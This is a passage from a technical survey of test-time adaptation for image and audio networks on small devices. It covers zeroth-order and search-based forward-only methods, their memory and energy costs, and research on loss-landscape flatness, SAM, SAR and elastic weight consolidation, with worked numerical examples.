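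Forward-only adaptation uses ordinary inference passes instead of backpropagation. A device that can classify an image can also compute the entropy of its prediction, so it can test a change to the network by checking whether the entropy falls. Some methods use such tests to estimate a gradient, and others use them to search for good values of a few parameters. Methods that correct activation statistics don't need these tests, and neither does T3A, which replaces the final classifier's templates.

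### Estimating a gradient from two passes

Zeroth-order estimation approximates the gradient from values of the loss alone. Let θ be the list of d numbers that the device adapts, and L(θ) the loss on the current pictures. The device computes L(θ) during normal inference. It then flips a coin for each number, adds or subtracts a small amount c accordingly, and runs the same pictures again. If ε is the list of coin flips, written as +1 or −1, the estimate is

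ĝ = [L(θ + cε) − L(θ)] / c · ε

and the device takes a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose there are two numbers, the true gradient is (4, 1), and c is 0.01. There are four possible outcomes:

| ε | Change in loss | Change divided by c | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +0.05 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| (+1, −1) | +0.03 | 3 | (3, −3) |
| (−1, +1) | −0.03 | −3 | (3, −3) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.05 | −5 | (5, 5) |

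The four estimates average to the correct answer, (4, 1), but each one is wrong on its own because the extra pass measures only the combined effect of changing both numbers, and the formula assigns that whole effect to each number.

With more numbers, the estimate for each one also includes the effects of all the others, with random signs. For d numbers, the expected squared error is (d − 1) times the squared length of the true gradient. With 10,000 numbers, the typical error is about 100 times as long as the gradient itself. Averaging q independent estimates divides the squared error by q, but takes q extra passes. The device can also take very small steps and let the errors cancel over many batches. A sufficiently small step will almost never raise the loss on the current pictures, but may reduce it very little.

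*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes ZOA, a method that uses this approach to adapt normalisation layers. (ZOA divides by each entry of ε instead of multiplying, which gives the same result when the entries are +1 or −1.) The loss combines entropy with a penalty for features whose mean and standard deviation differ from those on source data. About 32 unlabelled source images are enough to record the source statistics before deployment.

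ZOA also stores up to 32 sets of earlier adjustments. When the statistics of the network's first layer change sharply, it saves the current set and begins a new one. It then uses a weighted mixture of the saved sets, and estimates gradients for the mixture weights from the same two passes. A wildlife camera could therefore reuse last winter's adjustments when snow returns. When the store is full, ZOA deletes the older of the two most similar sets.

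On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, ZOA raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ViT-Base from 54.2% to 59.7%. Deng and colleagues then repeated the 15 corruptions nine times without resetting the network, and accuracy reached 62.8% in the last round. Without the store, it reached only 60.2%, so most of the later improvement depends on conditions recurring.

On an 8-bit ResNet-50, estimating gradients was at first only slightly more accurate than re-estimating the normalisation statistics. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy from 18.3% to 31.6% with one forward pass per image. ZOA, which estimates gradients, used two passes per image and reached 32.8% in its first round. Its accuracy rose to 35.0% by the tenth round with c set to 0.01, but was only 30.7% with c set to 0.05.

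Adaptation can still be accurate when the gradient is noisy. On an uncompressed ViT-Base, ZOA reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best of five methods that use backpropagation. The methods also minimise different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator.

All of these results come from batches of 64 pictures. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ZOA scored 58.5% with batches of that size but 0.06%, no better than guessing, when it updated after every picture. One picture gives a poor estimate of the feature statistics, and the effects of a bad update carry over to the next picture. Both passes must use the same pictures, so the device has to keep the whole batch. Sixty-four greyscale pictures of 96 by 96 pixels take 590 kB, more than the RAM of any Cortex-M4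 or M7 in Pavan and colleagues' survey.

### Searching for a few good numbers

With only a few numbers to adapt, a device can search for good values by trial and selection. A common procedure for this is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a cloud of plausible settings, with a centre and a covariance matrix that describes the cloud's size and shape. The search works as follows:

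1. Draw several candidate settings at random from the cloud.
2. Try each candidate in the network and compute its loss.
3. Rank the candidates and move the centre to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the cloud in directions where good candidates lay, and adjust its overall size.
5. Draw new candidates from the new cloud and repeat.

Suppose the candidates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give entropies of 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. The two with the lowest entropy are (1, 0) and (0, −1). Weighting them equally moves the centre to (0.5, −0.5), and the next candidates lie around that point.

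CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates by loss, so the loss doesn't need to be smooth. But the ranking doesn't show how much better one candidate is than another, and with two candidates it shows only which is better. This is partly why Deng and colleagues chose gradient estimation for ZOA.

FOA, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses CMA-ES to search for prompts, which are extra vectors that a vision transformer processes alongside the image patches. The transformer's weights stay fixed. FOA uses up to 28 passes per image. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, it raised the accuracy of an uncompressed ViT-Base from 55.5% to 66.3%. When they limited it to two passes on the 8-bit version, accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 58.2%. Prompts also work poorly in convolutional networks. On the 8-bit ResNet-50, FOA with two passes scored 26.7%, about five points less than re-estimating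 the normalisation statistics.

Luo and colleagues' method, ELaTTA, moves the search to the end of the network, where each trial takes very little computation. Before deployment, the developer runs source pictures through the network and finds the 16 directions in which the final features vary most. For ViT-Base, these features are a list z of 768 numbers. On the device, the network computes z once, and CMA-ES then searches for 16 coefficients p in

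z′ = z + Vp

where V holds the 16 directions and takes about 0.05 MB. The search tries 12 candidates in each of eight rounds. Each of the 96 trials runs only the final classifier, and ELaTTA keeps the candidate with the lowest entropy.

Luo and colleagues ran ELaTTA on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB of memory, using an uncompressed ViT-Base and one picture at a time:

| | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Time per picture | Peak memory |
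|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.0% | 663 ms | 1,081 MB |
| ELaTTA | 57.9% | 754 ms | 1,109 MB |

ELaTTA restarted its search from scratch for each image in this test. Starting each search from the previous image's coefficients instead raised accuracy in the main experiments from 57.8% to 59.8%. FOA scored 1.4% when it adapted continually to one image at a time.

Searching so late in the network limits what ELaTTA can repair. No choice of p can undo the part of a corruption's effect that moves the features at right angles to the 16 directions. With batches of 64, ELaTTA scored 30.8% on low-contrast pictures, slightly below the unadapted network's 32.0%, while FOA scored 62.8%. Across all corruptions, FOA scored 61.6% and ELaTTA 59.5%.

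The device also has to stop searching at the right time. Eight rounds gave the best accuracy, but ten gave lower accuracy than no adaptation. The device can't detect this decline from entropy, because the lowest entropy found so far never rises as the search continues. Luo and colleagues identified the best number of rounds from labelled benchmark results, which a deployed device wouldn't have. The same setting raised average accuracy on three other datasets from 60.0% to 63.7%.

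Much of the benefit of adapting a small network may come from something other than correcting domain shift. ELaTTA raised the accuracy of MobileNet-V4, a network designed for mobile devices, by 8.9 points on clean pictures but only 1.9 points on corrupted ones.

The version closest to what a microcontroller could use recognises spoken keywords. It searches for two coefficients, and its directions would take 256 bytes to store at 32 bits per number. With background noise 100 times as powerful as the speech, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.2%. Luo and colleagues report only accuracy for this version, so its time and energy use on a small chip are unknown.

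### Correcting the statistics of a single picture

LeanTTA adapts batch normalisation statistics to one picture at a time and computes no loss. Since replacing the source statistics outright fails with a single picture, LeanTTA makes only a small correction in each layer. Take the foggy feature from earlier, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 on the source data, and a mean of 1 in the current picture:

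1. The layer measures the feature's mean over all positions in the picture, which is 1.
2. It mixes 90% of the source mean with 10% of the new one: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.
3. It measures how far the mixed means lie from the source means. For each feature, it squares the difference and divides by the source variance, which gives 0.01 here. If the layer has 64 such features, the total D is 0.64.
4. It converts the total to a number between 0 and 1: d = 1 − e^(−D) = 0.47.
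5. It moves the mean part of the way back towards the source: 0.9d × 2 + (1 − 0.9d) × 1.9 = 1.94.
6. It normalises the feature with this mean, then restores the source statistics for the next picture.

The variance is mixed the same way. The final mean moves only 6% of the way from 2 to 1, and these settings limit the movement to between 1% and 10%. A larger shift produces a smaller percentage, because Dong and colleagues give less weight to extreme statistics from a single image. Each layer makes its own correction, so the effects can add up.

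Dong and colleagues tested LeanTTA on CIFAR-10-C images with 19 types of corruption in random order. LeanTTA raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.8% for an 8-bit ResNet-18 and from 66.4% to 72.3% for an 8-bit MobileNetV2. TENT, which updated after each image, scored about 10%, the same as guessing. The paper's headline improvement of 15.7% is over RealisticTTA, another forward-only method, which did worse than no adaptation in that test. On CIFAR-100-C, LeanTTA slightly reduced the 8-bit MobileNetV2's accuracy, from 40.4% to 40.0%.

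They also tried LeanTTA on a natural shift in sound. They trained a network to detect birdsong in recordings from a single night around Ithaca, New York, and tested it on recordings that people in Britain had made with their phones. LeanTTA raised the 8-bit network's F1 score, which balances missed birds against false alarms, from 70.1 to 71.7 out of 100.

LeanTTA resets the network after each picture, which prevents errors from building up but wastes information when conditions change slowly. On gradually changing CIFAR-10-C pictures, LeanTTA reached 73.5% accuracy, while EATA, which uses backpropagation, reached 79.6% with an uncompressed MobileNetV2 and batches of 64.

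Dong and colleagues merge normalisation layers into the convolutions only in the half of the network nearest the output, because merging all of them would leave LeanTTA none to correct. In their tests, adapting only the first half worked about as well as adapting every layer, and sometimes better.

Bohdal and colleagues use more than one picture without updating any weights. Before deployment, they train the network to take a buffer of recent unlabelled pictures as a second input and to rely more on the relevant ones. They argue that pictures from nearby cameras at similar times of day may be more useful than pictures from the same camera in very different conditions. However, the buffer takes memory, and the developer has to train the network specially.

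### Borrowing adjustments from other devices

If a small device belongs to a fleet with more powerful ones, it can use their adaptations. In *Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging* (Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), the powerful devices adapt by backpropagation and share the results through a server. The small device then uses forward passes to decide how to combine them.

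Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ₁ to θ_M the weights that M other devices have adapted to their own conditions. The small device uses

θ = θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + w_M(θ_M − θ₀)

and adapts only the coefficients w. This keeps d small, so zeroth-order estimation is less noisy. In practice each group of weights has its own coefficients. The server discards the smallest 60% of the differences and combines similar ones, which leaves at most five coefficients per group.

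For each update, the device runs the batch once with a random change added to the coefficients and once with the same change subtracted. It estimates the gradient from the difference between the two losses. Instead of storing the random change, the device stores the random seed and regenerates the change when needed.

Mitsuzumi and colleagues tested each ImageNet-C corruption using models adapted to the other 14. Accuracy for a vision transformer rose from 39.8% to 45.7%. Merging with fixed coefficients already reached 44.9%, so forward-only tuning and combining similar differences together added less than one percentage point. A device that can't adapt at all could therefore get most of the benefit by downloading a merged model. Either way, it needs an occasional connection and other devices that have already encountered useful conditions.

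### How cheap is it?

The table compares the resources each method used. The accuracies aren't directly comparable between rows because the tests used different starting weights and datasets. FOA's result comes from Luo and colleagues, who did not reset FOA between corruptions. LeanTTA's result is on CIFAR-10-C, and the others are on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Network | Pictures per update | Forward passes per picture | Accuracy | Memory | Hardware |
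|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOA, first round | 8-bit ViT-Base | 64 | 2 | 54.2% → 59.7% | 207 MB (estimate) | GPU |
| FOA | 32-bit ViT-Base | 64 | up to 28 | 55.0% → 61.6% | 1,300 MB | GPU |
| ELaTTA | 32-bit ViT-Base | 1 | 1, plus 96 through the classifier | 55.0% → 57.9% | 1,109 MB | Raspberry Pi 5 |
| LeanTTA | 8-bit ResNet-18 | 1 | 1 | 75.9% → 78.8% | 11.2 MB | Raspberry Pi Zero 2W |
| Model merging | 32-bit ViT-Base | 64 | 3 | 39.8% → 45.7% | slightly more than inference | not stated |

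These methods use less memory than backpropagation. Deng and colleagues measured 5,165 MB for TENT on an uncompressed ViT-Base, against 819 MB for inference alone. But two of the lowest figures are less reliable than they look. Deng and colleagues estimated ZOA's 207 MB by dividing the figure for a 32-bit network by four. LeanTTA's 11.2 MB matches one byte for each of ResNet-18's roughly 11.2 million weights, and Dong and colleagues report the same figure without adaptation, so it seems to leave out activations. None of the five methods has results from a microcontroller.

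Forward-only methods often take more time than methods that use backpropagation. Deutel and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a TENT update would take about as much as three forward passes. ZOA uses only two forward passes but gets a much noisier gradient. FOA uses 28, which would take about nine times as much computation as a TENT update. On the Raspberry Pi 5, where one pass through ViT-Base takes 0.65 seconds, FOA would take about 18 seconds per picture. When Luo and colleagues compared FOA with SAR, which uses backpropagation, FOA needed less than a quarter of the memory (702 MB against 2,996 MB) but took seven times as long (0.273 seconds against 0.037).

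The number of passes can also be a misleading guide to time and energy. On the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, RealisticTTA took 19.6 seconds and 46 joules per picture with MobileNetV2, although it uses only two forward passes. TENT took 0.45 seconds and about 1 joule. LeanTTA uses one pass, but it raised the time per picture for the 8-bit MobileNetV2 from 0.50 to 0.95 seconds and the energy from about 1 to 2 joules, partly because the unmerged normalisation layers run more slowly. For ResNet-18, which has far fewer of these layers, the time rose only from 0.16 to 0.19 seconds.

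The total energy a battery-powered device uses also depends on how long adaptation continues. Mitsuzumi and colleagues suggest stopping the updates once the network has adapted and restarting them after another large shift. A camera would then run the extra passes mainly in the days after someone moved it. LeanTTA can't save energy this way, because it discards its corrections after every picture and must recompute them for the next. Dong and colleagues propose freezing the corrected statistics while conditions stay the same, but have not tested this.

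## How does the shape of the loss landscape affect adaptation?

Most adaptation methods change some of a network's weights. How much a change helps or harms depends on the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible weight settings. For a network with two weights, the surface would resemble a hilly map, where the weights give the east and north coordinates and the loss gives the height. Real networks have thousands or billions of weights, but the same terms apply. Training moves the weights to low ground. Because the loss is an average over the data, domain shift changes the surface, and the trained weights may no longer be at a low point.

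### Curvature and sharpness

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes, which for a single weight is the second derivative. When there are many weights, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions.

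Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure it as

sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

where w is the list of weights, ε is a small change to them and ρ is the greatest length that the change may have. At the bottom of a valley with curvature h, a single weight has a sharpness of ½hρ². A minimum with low sharpness is flat.

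A network at a flat minimum copes better with some domain shifts than one at a sharp minimum. If new data move the whole loss surface sideways, the loss at the trained weights stays low in a wide valley but rises in a narrow one. A one-dimensional example shows why flatness can't help with every shift.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss on the source data is ½hθ², so training sets θ to 0. Compare a flat network (h = 1) with a sharp one (h = 4).

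In the first case, the shift moves the best value of the weight by a fixed distance δ. The loss becomes ½h(θ − δ)², which is ½hδ² at θ = 0 and zero at the new optimum. In the second case, the shift adds a fixed slope g, making the loss ½hθ² + gθ. The new optimum is at −g/h, where the loss is g²/(2h) lower than at θ = 0. The table gives the excess loss, which is the loss of the unadapted weight minus the lowest possible loss on the new data.

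| Shift | Excess loss, flat network (h = 1) | Excess loss, sharp network (h = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the optimum by δ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Adds a slope of g = 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

For a single network, the two cases describe the same event. Expanding the first loss gives ½hθ² − hδθ + ½hδ², which is the source loss plus a slope of −hδ and a constant. The cases differ only when someone compares two networks and has to decide what fog does equally to both. The flat network does better if fog moves both optima equally far, while the sharp network does better if fog adds the same slope to both losses. The curvature of each network doesn't determine which comparison is right.

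Curvature also affects how fast a device can adapt. One gradient step of size α multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − αh. With α = 0.1, ten steps cover 65% of the distance in the flat network and 99.4% in the sharp one. In the first case, the excess loss is then 0.015 in the flat network and only 0.00002 in the sharp one, although the flat network started with a lower loss. But a step size above 2/h makes the weight overshoot the optimum by more at each step. The sharp network becomes unstable at step sizes above 0.5, and the flat one only above 2. A developer who has to fix the step size before deployment might reasonably prefer the flat network for that reason alone.

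### Training for flat regions

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, trains a network to have a low loss at its own weights and at all nearby weights:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Suppose one valley has a curvature of 100 and a lowest loss of 0, while another has a curvature of 1 and a lowest loss of 0.05. Ordinary training favors the first. Within a distance ρ = 0.1 of the bottom, the highest loss is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the first valley and 0.05 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.055 in the second, so SAM favors the second.

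Finding the true maximum at every training step would take far too long, so SAM assumes that the surface is straight over such a short distance. One step works like this:

1. Backpropagation computes the gradient at the current weights.
2. SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, which is uphill. With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the change is (0.03, 0.04).
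3. Backpropagation computes the gradient again at this higher point.
4. SAM returns to the original weights and takes a normal downhill step using the second gradient.

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes two backpropagations, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. A wide ResNet trained with SAM still made fewer errors, misclassifying 1.6% of CIFAR-10 test images compared with 2.2% for ordinary training, and 12.8% of CIFAR-100 test images compared with 16.1%.

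These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the results aren't evidence about domain shift. The theorem that motivates SAM also assumes that training and test data share a distribution. It is also somewhat unclear why SAM works. Foret and colleagues dropped a second-order term from the gradient to save computation, and when they put it back in an early experiment, performance got worse.

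Another way to reach flat regions is to average weights from different moments in training. With a large step size, training bounces between the walls of a valley. If h = 4 and the weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.2, each value has a loss of 0.08, but their average is 0 and has no loss at all. Stochastic weight averaging collects the weights at regular intervals late in training. In the notation of *SelfReg* (2021), the average is

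w_avg = (w_m + w_(m+c) + … + w_(m+kc)) / (k + 1)

where m is the training step at which averaging starts and c is the interval. *SWAD* (2021) adapts this to networks that will have to work in unfamiliar domains, averaging the weights after every training step over a chosen stretch of training. In its comparison, even the plain version found flatter minima than SAM. Averaging only makes sense if the weights lie in the same valley. Otherwise the average may sit on the ridge between them, unless a low-loss path happens to join the two.

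All this extra work happens on the training computer, where SAM roughly doubles the computation and averaging needs memory for one more copy of the weights. The finished network is the same size as before and takes the same time and energy to run. A developer can therefore reasonably try either method even if the likely gain is small, which isn't true of most of the methods in the previous sections.

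### Evidence that flat networks are more robust

Yoo and Yoon (2025) try to prove a connection between flatness and domain shift in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They start from the fact that a change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, the output is 6. Raising the input by 0.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight by 0.2. A network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly should therefore also tolerate slight changes in its inputs, and vice versa.

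This suggests why augmentation, or training on altered copies of the pictures, makes networks more robust. If the altered copies include every picture within some small distance of the original, training lowers the loss around each input, and so around the weights. Yoo and Yoon prove that the sharpest perfect solution on the augmented data is no sharper than the sharpest one on the original data. Their proof doesn't show which solution training will find.

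They then derive an upper limit on the loss in a new domain. One term in it is half the divergence between source and target:

½ Div(D, T) = sup over A of |P_D(A) − P_T(A)|

Here A is any set of pictures, and P_D(A) and P_T(A) are the probabilities that a source picture and a target picture belong to it. If every target picture is foggy and no source picture is, this term equals 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the limit then holds for any network, however flat its loss landscape, which makes the theory useful mainly for small shifts.

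Yoo and Yoon trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation. All three flatness measures in the table compare the loss at the trained weights with the loss nearby, and lower values mean a flatter loss landscape.

| Training | PAC-Bayes measure | Low-pass measure | Local sharpness | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 30.5% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 15.2% |
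| RandAugment | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.3 | 19.7% |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 10.6% |
| DeepAugment | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 31.9% |
| StyleAug | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.8 | 30.5% |

The three augmentations that made the network flatter on every measure also cut its errors substantially. DeepAugment produced by far the flattest network on the PAC-Bayes measure but one of the sharpest on local sharpness, and its error was slightly higher than with ordinary training. Yoo and Yoon point out that on CIFAR, DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost no pictures close to the originals, so their theorem doesn't apply to either. On ImageNet, where DeepAugment does produce such pictures, it lowered the corruption error from 69.4 to 56.7, more than any of the other four augmentations did.

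However, flatness may not have caused the improvement. Augmentation also exposes the network to images that resemble corrupted ones, which would help regardless of how augmentation changed the loss landscape. The benefit also depended on the kind of shift. PixMix, the best method on CIFAR-10-C, lowered accuracy on the four image styles of Office-Home from 68.2% to 63.7% in tests with a larger network.

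### Flatness in quantised sensor models

*Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2025) studies two networks small enough for specialised chips. ECON-T compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN. The part on the detector has 2,288 parameters and must run on no more than 100 milliwatts, amid high radiation that can flip bits in its memory. The other network, the fusion model, uses camera images to estimate the strength of plasma instabilities in a fusion device.

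Baldi and colleagues trained both at precisions from 3 to 12 bits, with and without two training penalties meant to make them more robust. They measured the curvature at the end of training and looked for barriers of high loss between separately trained copies. Then they added noise to the inputs or flipped the five most sensitive bits in the weights.

For ECON-T, flatness was a good predictor of robustness. A penalty that pushes the rows and columns of the weight matrices towards orthogonality gave the flattest landscape with the fewest barriers, and these networks withstood both noise and bit flips best. However, they performed worse on clean data, which Baldi and colleagues say may be unacceptable in some uses. Versions with fewer bits also had flatter landscapes and withstood bit flips better, except at 3 or 4 bits, where quantisation itself did too much damage.

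In the fusion model, by contrast, curvature increased with precision from 5 bits upwards, yet the model withstood bit flips better at higher precision. Baldi and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to fewer barriers between the model's minima. The penalties led to steeper minima but still made the model more robust to noise at high precision. Curvature alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a fusion model.

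If this approach works, a developer could rank designs by their loss landscapes without simulating every kind of noise. But the two networks showed opposite patterns, so it is hard to know which pattern a third would follow. Flatness should also predict the effects of bit flips more easily than those of fog, because bit flips change the weights directly, whereas fog changes the loss landscape itself.

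### The same network can be flat or sharp

A more basic objection is that sharpness depends on which weights a network uses to represent its function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that changing the weights of a ReLU network (one that replaces negative values with zero) can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its predictions.

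Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can change the sharpness of a minimum, meaning its largest curvature, without changing the network's outputs. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁w₂x, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 when both weights equal 1, and about 100 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, although the outputs are identical for every x. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves a more general result for deep linear networks, in which sharpness can become arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough.

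Merging a batch normalisation layer into a convolution changes the scale of the weights, which changes the measured curvature without changing the predictions.

Rescaling also affects the first half of the worked example, where a shift moves the optimum "equally far" in two networks. That comparison means little unless both networks use the same parameter scale. If a developer stores φ = θ/2 instead of θ, the curvature rises from h to 4h and the distance to the new optimum falls from δ to δ/2, but the excess loss is still ½hδ².

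Curvature still matters when a device adapts by gradient steps, because two networks that give the same output for every image can respond very differently to the same adaptation procedure. The network with weights of 1 and 1 is stable at step sizes up to 1, while the equivalent network with weights of 10 and 0.1 becomes unstable above 0.02.

Researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues with measures that rescaling can't change. One is relative flatness, which combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact version for the last convolution of an image network and report that flatter networks had smaller gaps between training and test performance. For one picture, the curvature part of their measure is

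trace = ‖φ‖² · Σ p_c (1 − p_c)

where φ is the average input to that convolution and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two species and ‖φ‖² = 1, an even split gives 0.5, while 99% confidence gives about 0.02. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula. A network that is 99% sure a wildebeest is a zebra therefore gets the same low curvature as one that is 99% sure and right. Under domain shift, where networks are often confidently wrong, low curvature of this kind is poor evidence that anything is going well.

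### Sharper networks that do better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested the flatness hypothesis with measures that are robust to rescaling. They trained each network ten times per method, with the same ten starting points and data orders for every method. The table gives the averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Despite its name, relative flatness is higher for sharper networks.

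| Training | Relative flatness value | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% | 71.4% |

The flattest network did worst on clean pictures, and the sharpest did best on both clean and corrupted ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improved accuracy but made the network sharper, despite its name. But sharper networks weren't always more accurate, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights, nearly doubled sharpness without significantly improving accuracy on either kind of picture. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM sometimes produced flatter networks.

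A smaller experiment suggests one reason why good networks can be sharp. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and varied the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A small change in the weights moves the decision boundary slightly, which matters more when the gap is narrow. Networks that had memorised random labels were much sharper still, so high sharpness can indicate either a difficult but correct boundary or a useless one.

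Differences in confidence may explain some of the results in the table. The ordinary network classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, while the one trained with augmentation and SAM classified about 98% correctly. If the ordinary network also assigned probabilities near 1 to its answers, its curvature would be low for the reason given by Taleghani and colleagues' formula. Its test accuracy of 72% is also low for CIFAR-10, so the comparison may be more informative about bad networks than about how to choose between good ones.

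Yoo and Yoon found that augmentation made networks flatter on CIFAR-10, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it made them sharper, although both found that it improved robustness. The two studies used different networks, augmentations and measures of sharpness. The measures' resistance to rescaling can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mason-Williams and colleagues also found greater sharpness with a measure that isn't resistant to rescaling, based on how much the loss changes at nearby weights. However, they took that measurement extremely close to the trained weights, at 0.5% of SAM's radius, and a loss surface can be flat at that distance but steep further out.

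*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies two faults in a simplified version of relative flatness that is easy to compute. The first is another form of the rescaling problem. A classifier compares the scores of its classes, so adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights doesn't change its predictions. If zebra has a weight of 1 and wildebeest −1, adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, and the difference is still 2. But the simplified measure grows with the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 2 to 202. Subtracting the average across classes from each class's weights fixes this.

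The second fault bears more directly on domain shift. Other researchers had used the simplified measure to guarantee that small changes in the input would raise the loss only slightly. They reasoned that only curvature matters because a trained network sits at a minimum, where the slope is zero. But only the average slope is zero there, and the slopes for individual inputs can be large and cancel out. In Opazo's smallest example, two of three identical inputs are labeled as one class and the third as the other, and a slight change to one input raises its loss by over 210 times what the guarantee allows.

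Real networks show the same problem. Opazo took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the final features of 2,048 pictures by 0.1% in the worst direction. The effect of the slope was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. A corrected limit contains both:

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the features, g is the slope for that picture, and D is the largest distance between any two classes' weights. For small changes the first term dominates, and measures of curvature don't include it. Computing g requires the correct label, so a device can't check this limit on unlabelled pictures.

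A developer can judge SAM or weight averaging better by the model's accuracy on images from places the training data didn't cover than by a flatness score.

### Seeking flat regions during adaptation

SAR applies the idea behind SAM on the device. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, designed it after studying how TENT, which minimises entropy, collapses. They ran TENT on images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch. The gradients stayed in a stable range at medium severity, but at the highest severity they suddenly grew, then fell to almost zero as the network began to put every image in the same class.

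Niu and colleagues concluded that a few pictures with very large gradients were doing the damage. Simply discarding those pictures would require a threshold for gradient size, but typical sizes differ between networks and between kinds of shift. Entropy is easier to work with because its range depends only on the number of classes. SAR therefore does the following:

1. It computes the entropy of each prediction and ignores pictures above a threshold. With three species and a threshold of 0.44, for example, a picture counts if the network is 90% sure of its answer but not if it is only 50% sure.
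2. For the remaining pictures, it computes the gradient of the entropy and moves the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers a short distance uphill.
3. It computes the gradient again there, returns to the starting point and takes a downhill step.
4. It keeps a running average of the entropy. If this falls below a very low limit, SAR assumes that the network has collapsed and restores the original scales and offsets.

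The second and third steps are included because some confident images also have large gradients, and the entropy threshold can't catch these images. An occasional bad update should do less harm in a flat region of the loss landscape.

Flatness here refers to the entropy surface, since a device without labels can't compute the true loss. The two can differ badly. A collapsed network has very low entropy and a gradient near zero, so it scores very well by this measure. This is presumably why SAR also needs the reset, which Niu and colleagues include for a few extremely hard cases. SAR's successor, described in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds a store of typical features and two further penalties to keep the features from collapsing.

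Unlike SAM, SAR runs the search on the device. Each image that passes the filter needs two forward and two backward passes, about twice the computation of a TENT update. The saved scales and offsets take negligible memory, but backpropagation still requires storing activations. SAR also fails on some compressed networks, as discussed in a later section on compression.

### Protecting the sharp directions

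Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses curvature to decide which weights to protect during adaptation. It leaves the sharp directions as they are and limits changes to the weights that most affect the loss on the source data. The device can then learn by changing the weights that have little effect on that loss.

Ideally, an adapting device would minimise the sum of its loss on the target data, L_T, and its loss on the source data, L_S. It usually can't store the source data. But close to the original weights θ*, the source loss is approximately

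L_S(θ) ≈ L_S(θ*) + ½ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

There is no slope term, because θ* is a minimum of the source loss. F_j is the curvature for weight j, which the developer estimates before deployment from the source data, using a quantity called the Fisher information. Only one number per weight is practical, so the formula ignores interactions between weights. The device then minimises

L_T(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

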